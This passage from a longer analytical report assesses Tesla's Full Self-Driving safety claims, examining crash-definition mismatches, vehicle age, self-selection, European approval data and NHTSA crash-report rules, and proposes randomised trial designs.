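Teslas on US roads are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all US vehicles, according to S&P Global Mobility data cited by Reuters. Over those years, carmakers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring to more of their models. Ten of the 11 researchers Reuters consulted said that ignoring vehicle age skews the result.

Tesla's data give some idea of how large this bias could be. Tesla publishes a separate rate for cars without crash-avoidance features, which Koopman identifies as Teslas built before 2014 rather than newer ones with the features turned off. In February these cars had 250 major collisions in 214 million miles, or one per 855,000 miles. Other Teslas driven manually went 2.6 times as far between major collisions. Owners of ten-year-old Teslas may drive differently from owners of new ones, so the features may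 not explain the whole gap. But the gap arose without FSD, so it is hard to credit FSD with an advantage over a fleet of mostly older cars.

Tesla also argues that the old cars are a good proxy for the average US vehicle because they are about the same age. Overall, the old Teslas went 855,000 miles per collision and the average vehicle 660,000. Koopman points out that the match is much worse on non-highway roads, where the figures are 776,000 and 505,000. The overall match is also suspect because it compares restraint deployments with tow-away crashes. After a correction like Benedetti's, the old Teslas would crash more than twice as often as the average vehicle. The old Teslas are therefore a poor check on the US average, either because they are unusually crash-prone or because the two counts still measure different things.

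A buyer choosing between new cars would want FSD compared with recent models from other makers, and Koopman suggests GM's Super Cruise as a closer comparison. Waymo has shown that a much better benchmark is possible, at least for driverless taxis. According to Carrier Management, Waymo compares its cars with human-driven ones in the same cities, adjusts for the roads and neighborhoods they use, and counts the same category of crash for both.

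### Crashes missing from Tesla's count

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, the same window it uses in its Autopilot reports. This keeps crashes that follow a last-second takeover from counting as manual driving. NHTSA uses 30 seconds in its reporting rules. Koopman argues that drivers facing an unexpected hazard can take much longer than five seconds to respond, so Tesla's window leaves out crashes to which FSD contributed.

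This bias favors FSD, but the missing crashes are limited to those in which the driver took over more than five seconds before impact. If FSD swerves toward a truck and the driver grabs the wheel a second before impact, Tesla counts the crash. It would not count one in which FSD enters the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and the car hits oncoming traffic ten seconds later as the driver tries to get out of the way. A 30-second window would include such crashes, but also some that have nothing to do with FSD. At 30 mph a car covers more than 350 yards in the extra 25 seconds, far enough to meet a new hazard. The longer window would therefore give too high a count, and the true number of FSD-related crashes probably lies between the two.

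Tesla has not published how many crashes fall between five and 30 seconds. If the longer window added 10% to the 830 collisions, FSD's figure would fall from 5.3 million miles per collision to 4.8 million. Eliminating the eightfold advantage would take about 5,800 more collisions, or seven for each one Tesla counted, which is not plausible. But if matching the crash definitions has already reduced the advantage to about two and a half, about 1,200 more collisions would eliminate the rest. That is still a lot to attribute to the longer window, but other differences could explain part of the remaining advantage.

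Some crashes never reach Tesla's database. The cars report collisions automatically over a cellular connection, and Tesla acknowledges that poor coverage or damage to the communication system can prevent this. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data because the car was too badly damaged. He also cites the lawsuit over the death of Naibel Benavides, in which Tesla claimed not to have a crash report that the car had sent. The federal crash sample does not depend on the car's transmitter, so lost reports make FSD look better against the US average. Their effect on the total is probably small. If one major collision in ten were missing, FSD's figure would again drop only to about 4.8 million miles. The loss could be serious for counts of deaths, because severe crashes are more likely both to kill and to destroy the transmitter.

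Tesla's count of major collisions may miss crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, because a person is light compared with a car and hitting one may not slow the car enough to set off an airbag. Tesla comes close to conceding this when it explains why it did not use fatal-crash records, which include "certain non-deployment or difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types". The tow-away sample also misses these crashes if the car is still drivable, so the effect on the ratio is uncertain and may be slight. More importantly, FSD could hit more pedestrians than human drivers do without visibly changing Tesla's rate of major collisions.

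Former Tesla employees who labeled video for training the software told Reuters about clips in which FSD failed to recognize people in crosswalks and the driver took over at the last second. Others described cars striking animals without braking. Reuters did not see the videos, and employees whose job is to review failures will see many of them, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how common such events are. But counting airbag crashes is a poor way to detect this type of danger, and when a driver steps in successfully, the drive adds safe miles to FSD's record.

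Data on deaths and injuries would be a natural supplement, but Tesla doesn't publish it. The company says in the report that drivers supply injury information inconsistently and that privacy laws prevent it from getting much of the rest. Koopman replies that Tesla could count the lawsuits against it or sample data from its own insurance business. He adds that if Tesla could credibly argue that its death rate was lower, it would presumably spend the money to do so. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but Tesla's failure to publish a death rate isn't evidence that the rate is bad.

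### The claim of 32,000 lives saved

Tesla estimates that FSD could prevent more than 32,000 deaths and 1.9 million injuries a year in the United States. According to the researchers Reuters consulted, the estimate assumes that an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

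A sevenfold reduction would prevent six-sevenths of deaths, so saving 32,000 lives implies a starting total of about 37,000. That is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the national rate in 2013, so the estimate applies the ratio to essentially every road death. It holds only if people use FSD on all their journeys, including those they now prefer to drive by hand. Deaths would also have to fall in proportion to airbag crashes, but Tesla has published no death rate for FSD, and its measure may miss many crashes that involve pedestrians. Finally, FSD would have to cause the whole sevenfold reduction, but roughly a 3.3-fold reduction already appears in Teslas that people drive by hand.

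Tesla also used the ratio in a slide it showed regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026), which draws on correspondence that Reuters obtained. The slide stated that cars on FSD go more than seven times farther between crashes than the average US driver. Stan writes that this slide, too, assumes the replacement of every vehicle in the country. That objection applies to the estimate of lives saved, but a ratio of two crash rates needs no such assumption. The problem with the slide is that the two rates cover different kinds of crashes and cars.

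### Tesla's reply and the senators' letter

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but its published explanation of the method addresses some of the criticism. Tesla acknowledges that differences between its data and the government's may push the US average up or down, and says it kept adjustments to a minimum to avoid bias. It considers the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one. Tesla's *Article 39*, a regulatory document, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manual driving with crash-avoidance features. Tesla says the US average "simply reinforces that conclusion".

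Tesla is right to prefer the comparison within its fleet, which avoids the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes and most of the difference in vehicle age. But the comparison with the US average can't add support for FSD. In Tesla's report, the US average crash rate on each kind of road is about 3.3 times the rate for Teslas driven by hand, so FSD would look safer than the average even if it crashed twice as often as those Teslas. The US average adds only a comparison between Teslas in general and other vehicles, which is the part the mismatches distort. If the fleet comparison is biased, for instance because drivers use FSD on easier stretches of road, the comparison with the US average has the same bias.

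On June 16, 2026, the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine the claims. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), they raise four objections: the mismatch in crash severity, the age of the vehicles, the five-second window and the loss of data when a car can't transmit. All four come from Reuters and Koopman, so the letter adds political weight but no new evidence. The senators' example for the five-second window is also a poor one, because Tesla's window would catch most cases in which dangerous behavior by the system can force a driver to switch it off "moments before a collision".

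The senators' requests are more useful than their analysis. They asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated the sevenfold and tenfold claims or requested the data behind them, and whether it had looked into the five-second window and the missing transmissions. They also urged it to require companies to disclose miles driven, the number of vehicles on the road, crash severity, road type and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim. With that information, an outside analyst could compare FSD with its benchmark using the same crash definition and mix of roads, which Benedetti and Goodall could do only in part.

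The senators set a deadline of July 6. NHTSA said it had received the letter and was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). A few weeks earlier, the agency had referred Reuters' questions about the same statistics to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment, and as of that May it had taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

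## Full Self-Driving and manual driving compared within Tesla's own fleet

FSD breaks several European rules for driver assistance, for example by starting lane changes on its own. To sell it in Europe, Tesla needed an exemption and had to show that FSD was at least as safe as a system that follows the rules. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for the Netherlands on April 10, 2026. Around September 1, Tesla published part of the evidence it had sent to EU governments in early April (Hesse, *Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor*, 2026).

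This evidence includes North American crash counts and mileage for both FSD and manual driving on four classes of road. The manually driven cars have automatic emergency braking and other crash-avoidance features, so the comparison is about what FSD adds to those features. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit, had asked RDW for evidence on that question a few days after the approval, in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026).

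The figures cover January to October 2025. Tesla then froze the dataset for an audit with RDW that took several months. The audit checked whether each collision belonged under FSD or manual driving, removed duplicates and compared the records with data from the cars. RDW confirms in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it tested whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate, and that its own experts reviewed the statistics. But it mentions only data from cars driven in Europe, and it declined to tell Reuters whether it had assessed Tesla's US safety claims, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds*. It is therefore unclear how closely RDW examined the North American counts. Even a perfect audit would establish only that the counts are right, not whether the two kinds of driving are comparable.

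### Collisions on four classes of road

Arterials are main through roads that are not highways. Urban collectors carry traffic within towns, and local roads mostly lead to particular addresses.

| Major collisions, January–October 2025 | FSD collisions | FSD miles (millions) | Manual collisions | Manual miles (millions) | Rate ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 1,206 | 2,430 | 11,409 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
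| Arterials | 29 | 201 | 1,153 | 2,511 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collectors | 162 | 423 | 6,275 | 8,258 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local roads | 49 | 82 | 2,810 | 2,812 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |
| All roads | 382 | 1,912 | 12,668 | 24,990 | 0.39 |

FSD had fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving on every class of road, and all four differences are too large to be due to chance. Its rate of minor collisions was also lower, at 0.41 to 0.52 times the rate for manual driving. Tesla counts a collision as minor if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds but no airbag or other one-use restraint deploys.

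### Adjusting for the mix of roads

Over all roads, FSD had 0.200 major collisions per million miles, 61% fewer than the 0.507 for manual driving. But 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. The next table standardises FSD's rate to the mix of roads in manual driving.

| Road class | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
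| Highways | 45.7% | 0.118 | 0.054 |
| Arterials | 10.0% | 0.144 | 0.014 |
| Urban collectors | 33.0% | 0.383 | 0.127 |
| Local roads | 11.3% | 0.597 | 0.067 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.262 |

The standardised rate is 0.262, which is 48% below the manual rate. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be from about 42% to about 54%. The opposite calculation, which applies manual crash rates to FSD's own mix of miles, gives nearly the same result. At those rates, FSD would have had 752 major collisions, but it had 382, or 49% fewer. Unlike Goodall's correction of the Autopilot figures, this correction doesn't need a ratio between road types taken from other data.

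In these data, Tesla's sevenfold claim is the product of three factors. Cars using FSD went 5.0 million miles per major collision, about seven times Tesla's figure for the US average, 699,000. Teslas driven manually went 1.97 million miles, already 2.8 times that average (compared with 3.3 times in the February 2026 totals). FSD's heavier use on highways accounts for another factor of 1.3, which leaves a factor of 1.9. If FSD had no effect, Tesla could still have claimed, from the first two factors alone, that cars using it went 3.7 times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle.

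### Drivers choose when to use FSD

The remaining 48% gap would measure FSD's effect if, on each class of road, people used FSD under the same conditions as manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these may influence when drivers engage FSD. It describes its results as associations rather than estimates of FSD's causal effect.

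This self-selection probably favors FSD. Tesla's manual warns that rain, snow, fog and direct sun can significantly degrade the system's performance, so a careful owner will drive manually in bad weather. Some selection could work against FSD, for instance if people switch it on when they are tired.

A simple model shows how strong the selection would have to be. Suppose FSD has no effect, and on each class of road some miles are hard, with *c* times the crash rate of the easy ones. If hard miles make up a share *m* of manual driving and a share *f* of FSD driving, then

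apparent rate ratio = (1 + *f* × (*c* − 1)) ÷ (1 + *m* × (*c* − 1)).

The table gives the value of *c* at which this useless system would appear to prevent 48% of collisions.

| Hard miles as a share of manual driving | *c* if drivers never use FSD on hard miles | *c* if FSD's share of hard miles is a quarter of the manual share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3 | 19 |
| 20% | 5.7 | 10 |
| 30% | 4.1 | 7 |

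Drivers' choice of when to engage FSD is unlikely to explain the whole gap by itself. Manually driven Teslas crash 4.7 times as often per mile on local roads as on highways. If a fifth of manual miles are hard, the choice could explain the gap only if crash rates on hard and easy miles of the same class of road differed by an even larger factor and drivers never used FSD on the hard miles. If FSD's share of hard miles were half the manual share, the ratio of FSD to manual crash rates could never fall below 0.5, and hard miles would have to be implausibly dangerous for it to get as low as 0.52.

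Several smaller biases could together create a large apparent difference in crash rates, because their effects multiply. Three separate biases that each made FSD's crash rate look 20% lower than it is would together make it look about 49% lower (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

Tesla's European data show that collision rates can vary widely within a class of road. On each of the four road classes, manually driven Teslas with crash-avoidance features had 38% to 45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America. With the same mix of roads, the difference is 41%, almost as large as FSD's advantage, even though both groups were driven manually. On highways, manually driven Teslas in Europe had the same rate as Teslas using FSD in North America. Europe and North America presumably differ more than two sets of miles driven by Tesla owners in one country, so these figures do not estimate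 the bias in the FSD comparison. But they show that matching by road class is not enough to ensure a fair comparison.

Seasonal differences in crash rates do not appear to bias the result. FSD mileage grew during 2025, so more of it fell in the summer, and the manual crash rate on highways was 0.19 per million miles in the third quarter but 0.27 in October. Yet calculating the expected collisions separately for each quarter still gives 752. The weather on a particular day could still distort the result.

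### Newer cars in the FSD group

Tesla restricted the FSD group to cars with Hardware 4, the generation of computer and cameras it planned to use in Europe. The manual group includes every Tesla with crash-avoidance features, whatever its hardware. The FSD cars are therefore newer on average, and their owners, who chose to use FSD, may differ from other Tesla drivers.

Tesla's broader FSD totals suggest that the hardware itself makes little difference. The 4.4 billion miles Tesla reported in February 2026 are too many to have been driven by Hardware 4 cars alone, yet the rate was one major collision per 5.3 million miles, slightly better than the one per 5.0 million here. This is only a rough check because the periods differ, and it does not account for differences between FSD owners and everyone else.

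A separate study in the same evidence has a better control group. It compares lane changes in October and November 2025 by Hardware 4 cars whose owners had all enabled FSD. On highways, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, and manual drivers had 528 in 106 million. It is hard to believe that FSD caused the whole 99% reduction in the rate per lane change. FSD's minor collisions were only 52% lower over all highway driving, and some collisions during a lane change are another driver's fault. A more likely explanation is that manual lane changes include the tight merges and last-second swerves that FSD does not attempt or that drivers take over. The study removes the difference in hardware, but it seems to have a severe selection bias of another kind.

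It also shows that Tesla can identify manual driving in Hardware 4 cars with FSD enabled. Tesla could repeat the main comparison with that group without collecting new data, which would settle how much the newer cars affect the result.

Tesla's figures for automatic emergency braking are a poor substitute for crash data. Emergency braking activated 73% to 84% less often with FSD engaged than in manual driving, which Tesla interprets as fewer near misses. The largest reduction was on local roads, where major collisions fell least. FSD does its own braking, so the emergency system may activate less often even when crash risk has changed much less.

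### Crashes after the driver takes over

If a driver takes over from FSD more than five seconds before a collision, Tesla counts the collision as manual. This rule could account for the whole standardised gap only if Tesla had wrongly counted about 350 such collisions as manual, nearly as many as the 382 it attributed to FSD. That seems far too many for takeovers alone to explain.

However, 350 collisions are less than 3% of the manual group's total, so an error too small to notice in the manual figures could greatly change the FSD figures. Tesla could settle the question by publishing how many manual collisions happened within 10, 20 and 30 seconds of FSD switching off.

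### FSD's record in 2024 and 2025

Changes over time are some evidence that FSD itself reduces crashes on town streets. In the first ten months of 2024, cars using FSD had 67 major collisions on urban collectors and local roads, 11% fewer than the 75 expected at manual rates. That difference is well within the range of chance. In the same months of 2025 they had 211, 48% fewer than the 403 expected. The manual crash rate hardly changed. Tesla had released version 13, a major software update, at the end of 2024.

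Driver selection cannot explain this improvement if it was equally strong in both years. If it accounted for the whole 2025 gap on these streets, the 2024 software would have to have increased crashes there by about 70% (range 30% to 125%). That is possible, but it would mean FSD was a serious hazard in 2024 and driver selection happened to hide it. The selection may also have changed, since FSD mileage on these streets grew more than fivefold and the new users may have driven differently. Even so, better software is the simpler explanation for at least part of the change.

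The highway data provide no such support. FSD's collision rate on highways was 53% below the manual rate in 2024 and 45% below it in 2025, and chance could easily explain the change between the two years. The lower rate could reflect either a real benefit or a bias that stayed stable across both years.

### The European tests before approval

None of these collisions happened in Europe, and RDW has said that the European software differs from the US version, according to EVXL. Before approval, FSD's European record came from about a million miles driven by trained Tesla employees. Tesla reports no collisions "due to FSD performance", which could exclude collisions that Tesla attributed to other causes.

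A million miles is too few to show much. European customers driving manually have about 1.2 collisions, major and minor combined, over that distance, so even at their rate there would be about a 30% chance of no collisions. Tesla's trained drivers also drove nearly two million miles manually without a collision, so careful professional driving could explain both results.

Tesla also tested FSD on fixed routes in six cities and scored more than 230,000 encounters with junctions, crossings and other features, counting an encounter as a failure if the safety driver intervened. FSD passed about 99% of them, but drivers intervened in 191 of 2,707 encounters with stop signs (about 7%). There were no "safety-critical events". These results describe how a trained driver and FSD perform together and can't be converted into a crash rate for ordinary owners.

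RDW carried out more than 1,000 of its own test runs and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. Its conclusion is more modest than Tesla's. It considers FSD "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems", partly because the car monitors the driver strictly. RDW has also said that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety, and ETSC asked in its letter for the evidence behind this claim. RDW has not published an estimate of how many crashes FSD prevents.

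### The first Dutch customers

In June 2026, Tesla released collision figures for Dutch customers covering the eight weeks from April 10 to June 5. Tesla North (2026) reported the counts. The last column is an added estimate of how many collisions FSD would have had at the manual-driving rate.

| Netherlands | FSD km (millions) | FSD collisions | Manual km (millions) | Manual collisions | Expected with FSD at the manual rate |
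|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 16.6 | 0 | 158.7 | 33 | 3.5 |
| Other roads | 7.0 | 3 | 152.9 | 109 | 5.0 |
| All roads | 23.6 | 3 | 311.6 | 142 | 8.4 |

Tesla reported 3.5 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving. Highways made up 70% of FSD driving but only half of manual driving, and adjusting for that difference reduces the figure to 2.8. With only three collisions, the 95% range is also wide, from 93% fewer than expected to 4% more.

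In the Dutch data, FSD had no collisions in 16.6 million km on highways. By the rule for zero events, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 16.6, or 0.18 per million km, compared with 0.21 for manual driving. The data therefore point to some advantage for FSD on highways, but it could be as small as 13%. On other roads, where FSD had its three collisions, its true rate could be anywhere from 88% lower to 76% higher than the manual rate.

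Published accounts also differ on what counted as a collision. Vasquez writes in *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report* that Tesla included every parking-lot scrape, but Tesla's usual threshold is a sudden 8 km/h change in speed, which most scrapes would not reach. The count is very unlikely to include only major collisions, because the Dutch manual rate is about 2.6 times the 2025 rate of major collisions among Tesla's European customers. Tesla probably combined major and minor collisions, in which case the three FSD collisions may all have been minor.

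RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with FSD "without any relevant incidents". Tesla had counted three collisions over almost the same distance, so "relevant" must mean something more serious. An absence of deaths over that distance would be uninformative in any case. Vasquez puts the Dutch road toll for 2024 at 675 deaths over roughly 140 billion vehicle-kilometers, or 4.8 per billion. At that rate, 24 million km would produce about 0.1 deaths on average, and showing that FSD was no worse would take some 620 million km without a death.

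Tesla has since published totals for five countries. It claimed 5.2 times fewer collisions than in manual driving over 65 million km, as Thai (2026) reported in July, and 4.1 times fewer over 100 million km by September. If manual drivers in all five countries crash at the Dutch rate, these figures represent about 6 and 11 FSD collisions. With so few collisions, the changes from 3.5 to 5.2 to 4.1 are what chance would produce. Matta's *150 vs. 1* highlights a single FSD collision off the motorways in Belgium, compared with 150 in manual driving, but these counts can't show which is safer without the distance driven in each mode.

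FSD has also changed since the first figures. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far FSD can exceed the speed limit in Europe from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). By December 1, twelve EU countries allowed FSD. RDW, which receives monthly reports from Tesla, said that no relevant incident had required it to intervene, but RDW gave no mileage or figures on how often drivers took over, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). EU governments may vote on wider approval on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

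### Designs that would remove self-selection

More miles of data will make these comparisons more precise, but they will be fairer only if something other than the driver's judgment determines who has FSD.

The cleanest design is a randomised free trial. Tesla would offer FSD to a random half of a group of eligible cars for a few months, then compare all collisions in the two halves, whether or not FSD was on. The comparison would have to include every car offered FSD, even if the owner never used it, because counting only users would reintroduce self-selection. The five-second rule would no longer matter, since a crash after a takeover would count against the group offered FSD.

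Such a trial would be large, but Tesla has enough cars to run it. Tesla says its US fleet has over three million cars and drives 30 billion miles a year, or about 2,500 miles per car every three months. If owners used FSD for 30% of their miles and it halved collisions over those miles, total collisions would fall by 15%. A trial that counted both major and minor collisions would then need about 130,000 cars in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within three months. If owners used FSD for only 10% of their miles, the trial would need more than a million cars in each group. It would therefore work best among people likely to use the system heavily.

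Staggered access could achieve much the same without withholding FSD from anyone for long. If Tesla released FSD or a major new version to randomly chosen cars in successive weeks, the cars still waiting would serve as the control group. Europe's country-by-country approvals allow a weaker version of this comparison, with dates set by regulators rather than drivers. Researchers could compare changes in the crash rate of all eligible Teslas in countries that had just approved FSD with changes in countries that had not. But in the first Dutch figures, which covered eight weeks and 145 collisions, FSD accounted for only 7% of Tesla driving. Even if FSD halved the collision rate, total collisions would fall by about 3.5%, far too little to detect in a sample that small.

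Even without an experiment, analysts could improve the comparison by matching FSD and manual driving in the same cars, on the same stretches of road, at the same hours and in similar weather. Waymo's matched benchmark for its driverless taxis, described in the previous section, is a useful model. Tesla's 25 billion manual miles would provide an unusually good comparison group of modern cars with identical crash sensors. ETSC's spokesman has urged Tesla to give its data to a university for independent checking, which could sensibly include this matched analysis.

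Matching is less effective for FSD than for Waymo because FSD drivers, unlike Waymo passengers, can switch the system off whenever the road ahead looks difficult. They can do so for reasons that no map or weather record captures, and only randomly assigning access to FSD would account for those reasons.

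## Crash reports that manufacturers must file with the US regulator

NHTSA's Standing General Order sets the same crash-reporting rules for every company it names, currently 106, whereas Tesla decides which crashes go into its own safety reports. NHTSA publishes the reports filed under the order. It collects them to find defects, and they are much less useful for estimating how often cars crash.

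### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires manufacturers to report a crash on a public US road if a vehicle's partial automation system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. It covers only crashes in which someone died or went to a hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user.

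The injury or airbag deployment that makes a crash reportable can be in any vehicle, regardless of fault, so a Tesla hit from behind counts if the other car's airbag goes off. A car can also be "involved" without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others.

"Engaged" even includes a failed attempt to switch the system on, so a crash that a company marks "verified engaged" did not necessarily happen while the system was driving. Motorhead describes five Tesla robotaxi crashes that Tesla marked this way although a remote human operator was driving. Tesla uses a window of five seconds, but NHTSA keeps its window at 30. NHTSA explains in a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, that this allows for slow handovers and for drivers who are unsure whether the system is on.

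The company must report a crash within five calendar days of receiving notice of it. Notice can come from the car's own data, a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's phone call. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts, but the reports leave out crashes it never hears about.

### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 renewal

The current rules took effect on June 16, 2025. Until then, companies had one day to report a crash involving a death, a hospital visit or a vulnerable road user. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days, partly because its follow-up often did not begin for several days. It also shortened the form and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

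The amendment no longer requires companies to report partial automation crashes in which a vehicle was towed but nobody was hurt and no airbag deployed. NHTSA states this in a footnote to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, but in its public notices it describes the change more vaguely as refining the scope. Total counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore not comparable, although counts of airbag crashes still are.

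The tow-away rule still applies to driverless cars, where it is arguably least useful. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Fleet operators have a car towed if it cannot resume driving itself, even if it has no serious damage. Private owners have no such reason to tow a car, so a tow is probably a better sign of severity in the partial automation crashes that NHTSA no longer collects.

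The order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA needs periodic approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the information. The last three-year approval dated from March 2023. In March 2026, in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA proposed to extend a "currently approved" collection. By May it was asking to reinstate a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. Companies do not have to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval, but Tesla continued to file reports. NHTSA left the requirements unchanged and said it was planning a permanent regulation to replace the order.

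### Tesla's reports in 2026

NHTSA expects about 3,704 reports of partial automation crashes a year from 43 manufacturers. Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of the reported crashes, or nearly 4,000 since reporting began, according to Lambert's tally in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026). Tesla reported 135 crashes for March 2026, 207 for May, 209 for June and a record 236 for July (Lambert, *Tesla's record month*, 2026). Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people.

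These figures are not fully consistent. If Tesla filed 85% of 3,704 reports a year, it would average 262 a month, more than in its record month. However, NHTSA first described the total as a high-end estimate, and it allowed for growth in the use of these systems.

Motorhead counted 950 Tesla crashes from January to September 2026 in which an airbag deployed. The table's 2025 figures are calculated back from the growth rates Motorhead gives.

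| Tesla airbag crashes, January–September | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 206 | 536 | 160% |
| Other roads | 145 | 414 | 186% |
| All roads | 351 | 950 | 171% |

The 2026 total is plausible. It comes to 106 crashes a month, a little over half of Tesla's average for the four months Lambert lists. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), says airbag deployment is the most common reason for a report.

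The federal count for 2025 looks too low. In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla listed 382 major collisions with FSD in North America from January to October 2025, or about 340 over nine months, counting only cars with Hardware 4. The federal count should be much higher because it also includes older cars, Autopilot and a longer time window. But the two totals are almost equal, and the federal count for crashes off highways is lower than Tesla's, at 145 against roughly 215.

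Crashes in Canada explain some of this gap, as do collisions that set off a seat-belt tensioner but no airbag. Tesla may also have failed to report some crashes. The analyst's count for 2025 may be incomplete, because NHTSA keeps reports filed before June 16, 2025 in a separate archive. Missing some of those would exaggerate the growth. Tesla's reports have clearly increased, but the 171% figure needs a recount from both sets of files.

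Even an accurate growth rate would not show that FSD had become more dangerous. Motorhead argues that crashes are rising faster than miles, which would be true only if total mileage grew by less than 171%. The move toward city streets explains only a little of the increase. At the crash rates in Tesla's 2025 data, raising the share of non-highway miles from 36% to 42% would add about 7% to crashes per mile. The rest must come from more driving, a higher crash rate on the same roads, or better reporting, and crash counts alone can't show how much each contributed.

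### Cars that report their own crashes

Manufacturers differ greatly in how many of their cars' crashes they learn about. A Tesla normally sends crash data to the company over a cellular connection. Many other cars with partial automation don't, and NHTSA warns that the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts it and mentions that the system was on.

Ford was slow to learn of two fatal crashes involving its BlueCruise system, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. According to Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, Ford learned of the first from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second when federal crash investigators contacted it after a month. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up the program to transmit crash data. A company that can take weeks to learn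 of a death has probably never learned of many crashes in which an airbag deployed.

Tesla's 85% share of reports could therefore be well above its share of crashes. Suppose, for illustration, that Tesla hears of 95% of its reportable crashes and the other manufacturers hear of 25% of theirs. For every 100 reports, there would be 85 ÷ 0.95 = 89 Tesla crashes and 15 ÷ 0.25 = 60 crashes of other makes, so Tesla's real share would be about 60%. Tesla may also account for most of the miles driven with partial automation, as Lambert believes, so even a 60% share would not mean its cars crash more often.

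The number of reports also differs from the number of crashes. A company files a new version when it learns something important, which NHTSA expects for 9% of partial automation crashes. Two companies may also report the same crash if they have different information. In Jang's study of driverless cars, the raw files held 3,773 filings, and keeping only the latest version of each report reduced these to 3,336. Jang then removed parking-lot crashes and those where the driving system was not confirmed to be engaged, which left 3,031 reports of 2,668 crashes. Duplicates are probably rarer for partial automation, where usually only the carmaker reports. NHTSA supplies an identifier that links reports of the same crash, though it can be missing or wrong.

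### Redacted and late reports

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla withholds the written account in 99.9% of its reports, by Lambert's count, and nearly always withholds the other two items. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their written accounts.

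NHTSA still receives the full text, so redaction doesn't necessarily hinder its investigations. But it prevents outsiders from separating Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes, and often from learning what happened. In October 2025, two Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles struck them, and both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how Electrek matched these crashes to reports that list the system as engaged and the car's speed as zero. Because of the redactions, the public can't tell whether the system or the driver stopped the car in either case.

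Unredacted accounts would help, but they give the company's version of events. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other, based on the accounts of driverless-car crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The model's classification matched in only seven, because it tended to follow the operator's wording.

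Late reports also distort trends, because recent months look safer than they were until the missing reports arrive. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, so a single report three months late could in principle cost about $2.5 million.

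### Dividing the reports by FSD miles

Any crash rate calculated from these counts and Tesla's published mileage depends heavily on assumptions that nobody outside Tesla can check. By February 2026, Tesla had reported about 4.4 billion FSD miles in the United States and Canada. Dividing that by the 950 airbag crashes gives one crash per 4.6 million miles, slightly worse than Tesla's own figure of 5.3 million miles per major collision.

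| Assumption | FSD crashes | FSD miles (billions) | Million miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 950 crashes involved FSD | 950 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| A tenth happened more than five seconds after FSD was switched off | 855 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| A quarter involved Autopilot | 712 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Half involved Autopilot | 475 | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| All involved FSD, which covered fewer miles | 950 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
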